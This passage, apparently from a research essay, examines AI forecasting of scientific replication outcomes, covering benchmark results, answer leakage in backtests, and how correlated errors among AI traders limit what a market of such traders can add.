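where *r* is the share of claims that replicated. The last term measures how hard the task is, and it was almost the same in all three rounds, at just under 0.25. Discrimination fell somewhat, but the organisers think calibration did more of the damage. The claims that received the highest probabilities replicated far less often than the forecasts implied.

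The organisers offer several reasons. The teams had seen replication rates of 52% and 55% in earlier rounds and may have expected a similar rate, but only 46% of the new claims replicated. The new claims also came from a different source, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, and the sample was small, with 41 claims.

The first reason can explain only a small increase in Brier score. If a team's forecasts are right on average and it then adds 0.09 to each, its score rises by 0.09², or about 0.008. That could move a team from 0.245 to 0.253, across the 0.25 line, but it can't explain the much higher scores that several teams received.

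Sample size probably matters more. Suppose a team forecasts only 0.4 or 0.6 and picks the right side 65% of the time in the long run, for an expected score of 0.23. It would score worse than 0.25 about 1% of the time on 130 claims and about 9% of the time on 41. All the teams forecast the same 41 claims, so an unlucky selection could have worsened many of their scores.

It is unclear why the round 2 models were better. Those teams could train on the 132 outcomes from round 1, which came from the same programme as the new claims. Seven of the fifteen teams were also new, and the language models available to everyone had improved. The Center for Open Science promised a fuller analysis for the fall of 2026, but that analysis doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. There also seems to be no public account of what the best teams built.

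A constant forecast of 0.5 is a weak baseline in any case. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) tests a statistical formula called predictive power, which estimates the probability that an original result will replicate with statistical significance and in the same direction. Across a pooled set of replications, it scored 0.216, against 0.220 for prediction markets. Those claims differ from the ones in the challenge, so the scores are not directly comparable. But a sponsor could use this formula instead of the p-value rule to set opening prices, at almost no cost.

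### SCORE's machines learned to match experts

SCORE had already tried three automated systems. Penn State's Synthetic Markets used trading bots. The University of Southern California developed MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies developed A+. The teams' other methods included models based on measurable features of a paper, networks of linked facts, and analysis of how a paper's argument fits together.

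None of the three reliably identified the claims that replicate. Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science told The New York Times (2026) that the AI predictions were "still not that impressive", though he thought they might have some merit.

According to Rajtmajer and colleagues, the designers built all three systems to predict human experts' assessments of replicability rather than replication outcomes. This was practical because SCORE had collected many expert judgements but only a limited number of replication outcomes. The systems did match the distribution of the experts' judgements modestly well.

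A program can agree with good forecasters and still forecast poorly. Suppose experts distrust a claim if the paper is badly written or if the experiment seems unlikely to produce the effect, but only the second concern is related to replication. Bad writing is much easier for a program to detect. A program that learned to detect only bad writing would often agree with the experts but couldn't predict which claims replicate.

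The agreement can be surprisingly close. Let *a* be the correlation between the machine's scores and the experts' forecasts, and *b* the correlation between the experts' forecasts and the outcomes. The machine's scores can have zero correlation with the outcomes whenever

$$a^2 + b^2 \le 1.$$

Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with outcomes in Gordon and colleagues' pooled data. A machine's forecasts could therefore have a correlation of 0.81 with those prices and still fail to separate good claims from bad. They would also reproduce the traders' excess optimism.

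Training on outcomes avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee success. The teams in round 1 of the challenge had hundreds of outcomes to learn from, and they failed too.

### Forecasts of AI experiments

Outcomes are much easier to collect in AI research, where papers routinely compare several methods on the same benchmarks (standard tests). Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons to build a forecasting task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. A language model reads descriptions of two methods, such as two ways to make a chatbot break its safety rules, and predicts which will do better on most of the benchmarks.

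Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than the model's training data. The fine-tuned model, with a tool for searching older papers, was right on 77% of the test pairs. Models without the extra training, including OpenAI's o3, scored about 50%, which the paper describes as no better than guessing.

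Language models that haven't been fine-tuned may predict research results better than their scores in Wen and colleagues' test suggest, because the test counts inconsistent answers as wrong. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked about each pair of methods twice, once in each order, and counted a prediction as correct only if the model picked the right method both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, not 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% without fine-tuning. If it gave consistent answers on, say, 70% of the pairs, it must have been right on 74% of those.

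The test closest to a real market used 33 comparisons, each between an unpublished idea and an existing baseline. A language model had produced half of the ideas and human experts the other half, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The fine-tuned system was right on 21 of the 33 comparisons (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't report how many ideas beat their baselines. If most didn't, always betting on the baseline might have been as accurate as the system.

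Humans did not forecast those 33 comparisons. The paper's widely quoted human figure comes from 45 published pairs in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes apiece, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), against 29 (64.4%) for the system. Picking the best expert on each topic with hindsight raises the human figure to 60%. The system seems to be at least as good as experts making quick judgements, but this is weak evidence of how it would compare with experts who had a week and money at stake.

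Surface features explain only part of the system's success. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest hundreds of features that might distinguish the preferred methods, such as being more specialised. Across the 289 features they tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature favoured the better method and 68.5% when it did not.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan reached almost the same accuracy with a far smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on more than 10,000 pairs from public leaderboards, which raised its accuracy on 869 test pairs from 20% to 77.1%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning. The paper uses the same two-order rule, so random guessing would score 25%.

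The test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, however, so this result is weaker evidence about forecasting future work. The small model also did much worse outside its own field. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, its accuracy was 45.7%. The best of the other versions scored 49.1%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. On Wen and colleagues' test set, the best version scored 67.5%, well above untrained GPT-4.1 but well below their own fine-tuned system.

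Some versions had to write out their reasoning before answering, which would be useful in a market where people want to know why a price is low. But one version often gave superficial reasons, for example that an idea was better because it was "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates.

Both papers had thousands of outcomes to train on, but replication research has only hundreds. The poor transfer between fields suggests that a sponsor can't rely on a trader trained only on AI benchmarks to price claims in psychology. Newer models may need less special training, since the models these two papers tested without fine-tuning are well behind the current frontier.

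The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* may soon supply more test cases from social science. It is a contest to forecast the results of randomised trials, with $500,000 in prizes for a pilot and a first round opening in December 2026. Its announcement cites recent work in which language models forecast the effects of survey experiments no worse than people did. Predicting the size of an effect differs from predicting whether a published finding will replicate, but a market could offer contracts on either.

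### General forecasting in 2026

AI has come closer to the best human forecasters on questions about politics, economics and other current events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, on the institute's own benchmark. Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and half about future values in datasets such as economic statistics.

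On the market questions, an AI system called Cassi ranked above the superforecasters for the first time. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days. The human scores came from a single set of forecasts by 39 superforecasters in July 2024, while developers kept submitting new AI systems for two years. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that another one-off round of human forecasts would only "reset the clock" on this flaw. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the comparison does have a weakness, because the people and the newer systems answered different questions and the ranking depends on an adjustment for difficulty. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had settled by August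 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. It also hides the human forecasts from the bots. In its spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25, where zero means equal performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, their score was −20.03.

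The summer tournament was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, far too small a difference to distinguish from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the Metaculus method for yes-or-no questions takes the median forecast, and the weaker bots outnumbered the good ones. A market could reduce the influence of weak bots, but only after enough contracts had settled for them to lose most of their money.

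These results may not carry over to research claims. A bot can follow news about Tesla until the day it submits a forecast, but a replication produces no news until the team finishes it, and the original paper may be the only evidence available. The challenge results fit this explanation. The typical model in round 2 was less accurate than a good human market, even though general forecasting bots had almost caught up with professionals.

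### Beating the displayed price

A forecaster can do well on ForecastBench's market questions without knowing anything about the subject. Forecasters are given each question's market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and they can copy it. Good Judgment pointed to one model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, with the market price, using more than 400,000 forecasts. It found that 442 scored significantly worse than the price. None scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, a correction needed because a few of the 527 would appear to beat the market by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price in a test without that correction.

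Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they saw, which slightly overstates the result. The calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the displayed price (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084), so someone who copied the displayed price exactly would also have lost to it. Dominus gives a fairer comparison for the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, of which 204 (75%) did no better than they would have by copying the displayed price.

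The institute's own test models provide more direct evidence because they answered the same questions with and without the price. On ForecastBench's 100-point index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so their adjustments to it made the forecasts worse on balance.

Forecasters may have more room to improve on market prices in replication markets than on ForecastBench's market questions. About half of those questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, which left little to correct. Forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 0.50, and replication market prices are often in the middle of the range.

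Even a forecaster that scores worse than the market can improve it, if its errors are different enough. Let *q* be the market price, *f* the forecast and *o* the outcome, coded 1 or 0. A trader buys *f* − *q* contracts on each claim, or sells if the number is negative, and trades too little to move the price. Its average profit is

$$\overline{(f-q)(o-q)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\overline{(f-q)^2} - (B_f - B_q)\right],$$

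where the bars denote averages over claims and *B* is the Brier score of the forecasts or the prices. If this is positive, moving every price slightly towards the forecast also improves the market's Brier score.

Suppose a human replication market scores 0.22 and a model scores 0.23, where lower is better. If the model's forecasts typically differ from the market's prices by 0.15, the model makes an average profit of (0.0225 − 0.01)/2, or about 0.006 per claim, and improves the market despite its worse score. If they typically differ by only 0.05, it loses an average of about 0.004 per claim. Some of Dominus's 442 forecasters might therefore have been useful traders.

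Applying this formula to research claims requires AI forecasts and human prices for the same claims. The first two rounds of the challenge used claims from SCORE, which had also collected human forecasts, so the Center for Open Science could probably do the calculation for claims that have both. It doesn't seem to have published such a calculation.

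## Leakage when AI forecasters are tested on past claims

Replication contracts take a year or more to settle, and by then a newer model has usually replaced the one that made the forecasts. Developers who want faster results run a backtest, which tests a model on questions whose answers are already known. The FORRT database, which supplied the training data for the Predicting Replicability Challenge, documents more than 3,000 replication effects, according to the Center for Open Science. A developer could run a new model on hundreds of them in a day.

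An AI forecaster may already have the answers to the past claims it is tested on. Leakage is any route by which an answer reaches the forecaster in such a backtest. Leakage improves the forecaster's score without making it any better at pricing new claims.

### A forecaster with a memory and no skill

Suppose a forecaster remembers the outcomes of 30% of the claims in a backtest and has no skill on the rest. It correctly gives each remembered claim a probability of 0 or 1, for a Brier score of 0, and gives every other claim 0.5, for a score of 0.25. Its overall score is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, which beats both the Center for Open Science's target of 0.20 and the 0.22 of Chandrashekar and colleagues' human market. On new claims it would score 0.25.

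| Outcomes remembered | Brier score | Right side of 0.50 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 55% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.175 | 65% | 0.76 |

The table assumes that half the claims replicate and that a coin toss decides the side for forecasts of exactly 0.5. A forecaster that remembers one outcome in five can meet the target. A calibration check would not reveal that it is remembering outcomes, because every claim it puts at 1 replicates, every claim it puts at 0 fails, and about half of those it puts at 0.5 replicate.

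Vague memories also help a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaky forecast as a blend of the honest forecast *h* and the outcome *o*:

$$f = (1-w)h + w\,o,$$

where *w* is the strength of the memory. The gap between forecast and outcome shrinks by a factor of 1 − *w*, so the Brier score shrinks by (1 − *w*)². At *w* = 0.5, three-quarters of the error disappears. A forecaster with no skill that half-remembers 40% of the outcomes would forecast 0.75 or 0.25 on those claims and 0.5 on the others. It would also score 0.175, without a single suspiciously confident forecast.

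Zhang and Stadie measured the effect of leakage by training two copies of one model on the same text, except that only the first copy's news-style documents about past forecasting questions stated the outcomes. A single document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents per question improved it by 0.063. The gain was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. Famous findings that failed to replicate are probably the worst case, since the outcome was surprising and many people wrote about it.

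### How the answers get in

A model can learn that a finding failed to replicate from the replication report itself, if the report was in its training data. Deleting every replication report would not prevent this leakage, because the model can also learn of the failure from later papers that cite the original study together with the failed replication, reviews that leave the study out, and blog posts that argue about it.

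The best measurement of this kind of memory comes from medicine. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four language models descriptions of 675 finished cancer trials without their titles, enrolment figures or registry numbers. The models returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials, a rate that guessing could not produce. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was useless because they answered yes about 90% of the time or more.

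Web search is a second source of leakage. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues searched for evidence on 393 past forecasting questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and for 55% with DuckDuckGo. Some site owners had updated old pages without changing the date, and some old articles had new headlines in the sidebar. Similarly, a journal's page for a 2012 paper might now list a failed replication among the articles that cite it.

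These pages had a large effect on forecasts. On 93 questions where Google had returned a revealing page, a model scored 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, since most had no such page.

A search engine that ranks pages using later knowledge can leak that knowledge even if every page is correctly dated. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to the period before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. A search for an old psychology experiment could likewise bring up an early criticism that was obscure until the replication failed.

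Better filters leave much less leakage. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, estimates that about 1.65% of the system's search results contained information from after the cutoff. Removing all the suspect results changed the system's Brier score by 0.0002, although the automated checker had missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample. *OracleProto* (2026) reports a similar rate of 1.37% after filtering. Even at that rate, a program that read 50 results would come across at least one leak about half the time if leaks were spread evenly, though many of these leaks would be later facts that don't settle the question.

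Information about a paper can also reveal the outcome. When a trial ends, Fezzi's trial registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, which is low if the trial stopped early. The ratio of actual to planned patients separated completed trials from stopped ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.755, while the planned number alone did no better than chance. Similarly, a developer who downloads today's record for an old psychology paper might get a retraction notice, a correction, or a citation count that stopped growing after the replication failed.

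The choice of claims can make a backtest too easy even if no answer leaks. Holzmeister and colleagues mostly replicated the studies with the highest and lowest market prices, so a backtest on those studies leaves out nearly all the claims traders found hard to judge. Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem in general forecasting. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster can infer that she did not, because a yes could not have been settled before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and 10% in another, allowed such shortcuts. Replication contracts are less prone to this problem, since a finished replication can settle them either way.

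Finally, developers can tune a system to the test. Suppose a developer tries 20 useless prompts, with independent errors, on the 28 studies of Many Labs 2. The best prompt will still be right on about 19 studies, or 68%, which is within the range of human markets. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models play the participants in 14 of these studies and checked whether the simulated data supported the original finding. They tried 15 combinations of model and randomness setting. Their headline result was an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.77, but 9 of the 14 studies had replicated, so predicting success every time would have scored 0.78. The replication results had also been public since 2018, and the paper's list of limitations does not mention memorisation.

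Careless handling of a small dataset can also cause leakage. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* re-examined a machine-learning model trained on 388 replicated studies and found duplicate papers in its training data. If one copy of a paper is used for training and the other for testing, the model is tested on an answer it was trained on.

### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy would be to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 477 forecasting questions, of which 201 were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups. They still did much better on the older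 questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of the gap.

About 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to forbidden facts, but the advantage on older questions remained, so reading the reasoning did not reveal the problem. The advantage was larger for models trained to reason at length (0.086 Brier points) than for the others (0.064). *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such instructions fail because a model cannot reliably identify which of its information dates from before the cutoff. The paper proposes a system that splits a model's reasoning into separate statements and admits only those it can date. This is stricter than an instruction, but a model trained on data that includes the outcome might still select the permitted facts that point towards it.

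Some of the gap in Li and colleagues' test may not be leakage, because models legitimately know more about the period just before their training ended than about later events. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled after their training, so none could have memorised an answer, and four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. The two were about equally good on later questions. But DeepSeek-V3.2 also had more recent background knowledge, so the difference is an upper estimate of how much memorised answers improved its score.

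### Tests on replication data

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many replication outcomes language models have memorized. The closest test is in Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, where the main task was to reanalyse data from SCORE studies. As a check, the researchers gave a model only each paper's reference and claim, asked for the effect size, and flagged answers close to the published figure. Memorization did not seem to explain their results. However, the check covered only the original finding, and a model could fail to reproduce that effect size but still have memorized that the finding failed to replicate.

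*ReplicationBench* (2025), a test in which AI agents redo the analyses in astrophysics papers, includes a similar check. Without running code, models guessed fewer than 9% of the answers correctly. A precise number is harder to remember than whether a study replicated, so the rate for replication outcomes could be much higher. Lehr (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known psychology results but had little success predicting highly novel data. Memory could explain that pattern, but so could a real difficulty with unfamiliar experiments, and the model is now old.

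Researchers could easily test for leakage directly by giving a model the title of an original paper and asking who replicated it, where they published the result and what they found. Like the registry numbers in Fezzi's study, a correct reference would be strong evidence of memorization. The test would give only a minimum estimate of leakage, because a model can fail to reproduce information it has memorized.

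### What cleaner tests cost

A developer can limit leakage by testing a model only on claims settled after its training data ended. Fezzi did this with 136 cancer trials that were completed or stopped after GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, and the model's ROC-AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. Some of this drop may be because the newer trials were harder to predict, and the estimate is rough because only 35 of them had stopped early. Replications that postdate a model's cutoff are even scarcer. Published cutoffs are also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 to describe a meeting in mid-November, though it might have guessed the date from earlier reports. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff or using the model's release date instead, but this leaves even fewer claims. For replications, the safe date would have to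 come before the first preprint or conference talk about the result, not just before the journal article.

Withholding the outcomes is more secure, as in the first two rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge and the 30 unpublished SCORE results used in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026). But other researchers have to wait for the results, and each set of outcomes protects against leakage only until it is published. Simpler forecasters may need this protection less. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) describes statistical models that were right on 70% of past replications in cross-validation, where models are tested on studies left out of their training, and on 71% in a new project with a preregistered test plan. Such models are not trained on the later literature, so they have much less exposure to the outcomes.

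For systems that search the web, a frozen archive blocks most leaks. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combined about 20 million news pages saved before 1 July 2026 with live search results. A language model screened the live pages without seeing the question or the answer, and withheld 16% of them. A stricter review of 3,087 pages found 14 that had wrongly passed. The screening also removes some legitimate pages whose dates are unclear. A version for research claims would need an archive of scientific papers as well as news. An archive also can't remove what a model learned in training, so these questions won't be valid tests of new models trained on text from after July 2026.

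Training a model only on earlier text would remove its memory of the outcomes, but for a backtest on Many Labs 2, that text would have to end before 2018. Zhang and Stadie point out that such a model would be too outdated to stand in for a current one. Results from Wen and colleagues suggest that an outdated model could forecast much worse. After fine-tuning on the same pairs of AI research ideas, GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, reached 53.7% accuracy, against 77% for GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 is also a weaker model in general, so its age explains only part of the difference.

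Only live forecasts fully prevent leakage, because the answer does not exist yet. Their usual disadvantages are delay and small samples. The *AIA Forecaster* system scored 0.100 on 64 live markets, against 0.111 for the market prices, and its developers say the sample was too small to separate the two. Replication research could reduce the delay. There is no news to follow before the team analyses its data, so a forecast made a week before the analysis is about as hard as one made a year before. If teams routinely collected AI forecasts a week before analysis, developers would get results within weeks. The main limit on testing would then be the number of replications under way.

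### SCORE's outcomes after publication

SCORE's outcomes stopped being a clean test for new models in April 2026. The main replication paper is in *Nature*, and the Center for Open Science links to its data, materials and code, so any system with unrestricted web search can now look up the answers. A model without search may have learned them in training, depending on its cutoff date. Fezzi lists a cutoff of December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, so a backtest on SCORE could still be informative for GPT-5.5 but is suspect for Claude Opus 5.5. Even with an early cutoff, a backtest is suspect if developers trained the system on outcomes from the challenge's first round.

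Comparisons with human forecasters have also become less reliable. The human forecasts of SCORE claims are public too, so a newer model might reproduce them from memory. It would then look as accurate as the human crowd without adding any information to the crowd's price.

The published outcomes are useful for training and could also help measure leakage. The challenge forecasts were made before publication, so they are free of leakage from the published outcomes. A team might rerun its system with a newer model and find that its Brier score improves by 0.05 on the SCORE claims but by only 0.01 on claims whose outcomes are still secret. If the two sets are equally hard and the newer model's real progress helps equally on both, the remaining 0.04 of improvement on the SCORE claims is due to leakage. Zhang and Stadie used a similar comparison with archived forecasts and found signs of leakage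 in GPT-5.5's answers to general forecasting questions. For research claims, the comparison would need new, unpublished replications, and 41 claims, the number in the challenge's third round, would probably be too few to distinguish a difference of 0.04 from noise.

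## Correlated errors among AI traders

Error correlation is the degree to which two forecasters are wrong on the same claims. When ten AI traders make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out in the market price, but if they all make the same mistakes, the price is no better than one trader's forecast. A developer can easily run ten copies of an AI forecaster that does well in a clean test, and the resulting market looks more trustworthy than a single forecast even if its price is no more accurate.

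### How many forecasters a group is worth

Suppose *N* traders forecast the same claims. Each trader's error, the gap between its forecast and the best forecast anyone could have made from the evidence, has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of the summed errors is *N* variances of σ² plus *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error:

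$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)r\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)r\right].$$

The average of *n* independent errors has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of forecasters, which is the number of independent forecasters that would average out error as well as the correlated group:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

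As *N* grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*.

| Error correlation | 10 traders | 40 traders | 1,000 traders | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studied the same problem for estimates with normally distributed errors and found the upper limits on precision and value "remarkably low".

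The variance of the average can also be written as σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*], so the first few traders added reduce it most. Whatever the correlation, going from one trader to two achieves half of the maximum possible reduction, and going from one to ten achieves 90% of it.

Suppose each trader in a market would alone have a Brier score of 0.23, of which 0.20 comes from unpredictable chance in the replications. Averaging the traders' forecasts can reduce only the other 0.03. With ten independent traders, averaging would cut that part to 0.003, for a total score of 0.203. If the ten traders' errors had a correlation of 0.70, it would fall only to 0.022, for a total of 0.222.

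Human traders' errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds. At a correlation of 0.2, the 64 people who traded in the first round of Chandrashekar and colleagues' market would be equivalent to about five independent traders.

The formula leaves out any bias that all traders have on all claims, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their average. For example, adding equally optimistic traders to Gordon and colleagues' human markets would not have lowered those markets' inflated prices. A sponsor can adjust for constant optimism, but errors that traders share only on particular claims are much harder to correct, because nobody knows in advance which claims those are.

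### Ten copies of one model

Begin and colleagues tested the problem in a market. Their traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The traders chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They traded through an LMSR for three rounds, taking turns in random order and seeing the current price before each trade. They kept their gains and losses through the 50 questions of a trial, so accurate copies gained influence.

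The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market's answer was correct 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. If ten traders with 70% accuracy had made independent errors, a simple majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time. The market did not achieve that gain, but there is little evidence that it reduced accuracy. Its accuracy had a margin of error of about 5 points, and two other sets of ten-copy markets in the same paper scored 68.0% and 70.4%.

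Adding copies made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 67.6% with five copies, 68.0% with ten, 66.0% with twenty and 69.6% with forty. The effective number of forecasters, calculated from the observed errors, stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

A language model's answers are partly random, which helps explain this result. Suppose a copy answers one question correctly 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. A majority of forty copies will almost always be right on the first question and wrong on the second, because adding copies removes the randomness and leaves the model's usual answer. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, its majority vote fails on exactly those questions where shared influences make each member more likely to be wrong than right.

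### How training makes copies more alike

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that uses pairs of answers to make a model favour the preferred one. They compared checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from before and after this stage. The best evidence comes from Tulu 3, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its checkpoints. A pair of checkpoints from Princeton University provides a second comparison.

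| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Ten copies of the larger Tulu model would count as 1.9 independent forecasters before preference optimisation and 1.3 after it, probably because this training concentrates a model's answers on the type that raters preferred, so repeated samples match more often. The Princeton result is harder to interpret. The earlier checkpoint was barely better than guessing, and random guesses have uncorrelated errors, so some of the increase may mean that the model stopped guessing. A further stage of training on tasks with checkable answers raised the smaller Tulu model's correlation only from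 0.80 to 0.83, which is within the margin of error.

These experiments are a poor guide to exactly how correlated errors would be in a research-claim market. The models are small and old, and the questions have known answers. Many of the questions concern misconceptions that the models may have learned from the same web pages, which could inflate the correlation. The copies also couldn't search for evidence. Copies that searched the literature on a replication might find different papers, as Murphy's runs did on general forecasting questions, and their errors would then be less correlated.

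The copies' staking rule (confidence minus price) is also a heuristic and does not maximise expected profit. Finally, Begin and colleagues calculated the effective number from right and wrong answers, not from the way an LMSR combines trades. The flat accuracy from five to forty copies is more convincing than the figure of 1.4, because it doesn't depend on the formula.

### Different models make similar mistakes

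A sponsor could use models from several companies instead of copies of one model. In Begin and colleagues' tests, errors from different model families had a correlation of only 0.40, but even at that level, any number of models is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent forecasters.

The broadest evidence on different models comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 300 models. On one test, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the first test, the paper's regression implies that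 two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time when both miss a question.

Two traders who are both wrong on a yes-or-no replication contract must have chosen the same wrong answer, so this measure doesn't transfer directly to such contracts. The relevant measure there is how often both are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a group's accuracy. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of its 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

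Spiro measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. At that level, three models would count as 1.2 models with independent errors.

That figure is probably too high, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors by this definition, though neither has made a mistake. The human community on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If that was the best possible score, unpredictable outcomes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' errors. The correlation between their avoidable errors would then also be about 0.5, so the three models would count as about 1.5 independent ones.

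Newer models still resemble each other. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. The paper also sets out an identity that shows what this similarity costs. For forecasts *p*ᵢ with average *p̄*, and an outcome *y* of 0 or 1,

$$(\bar{p}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2.$$

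The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. The variance doesn't depend on the outcome, so a sponsor can calculate this benefit of averaging as soon as the forecasts arrive. For the five charity forecasts between 0.62 and 0.77, the variance is only 0.003. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.20, it would be 0.04.

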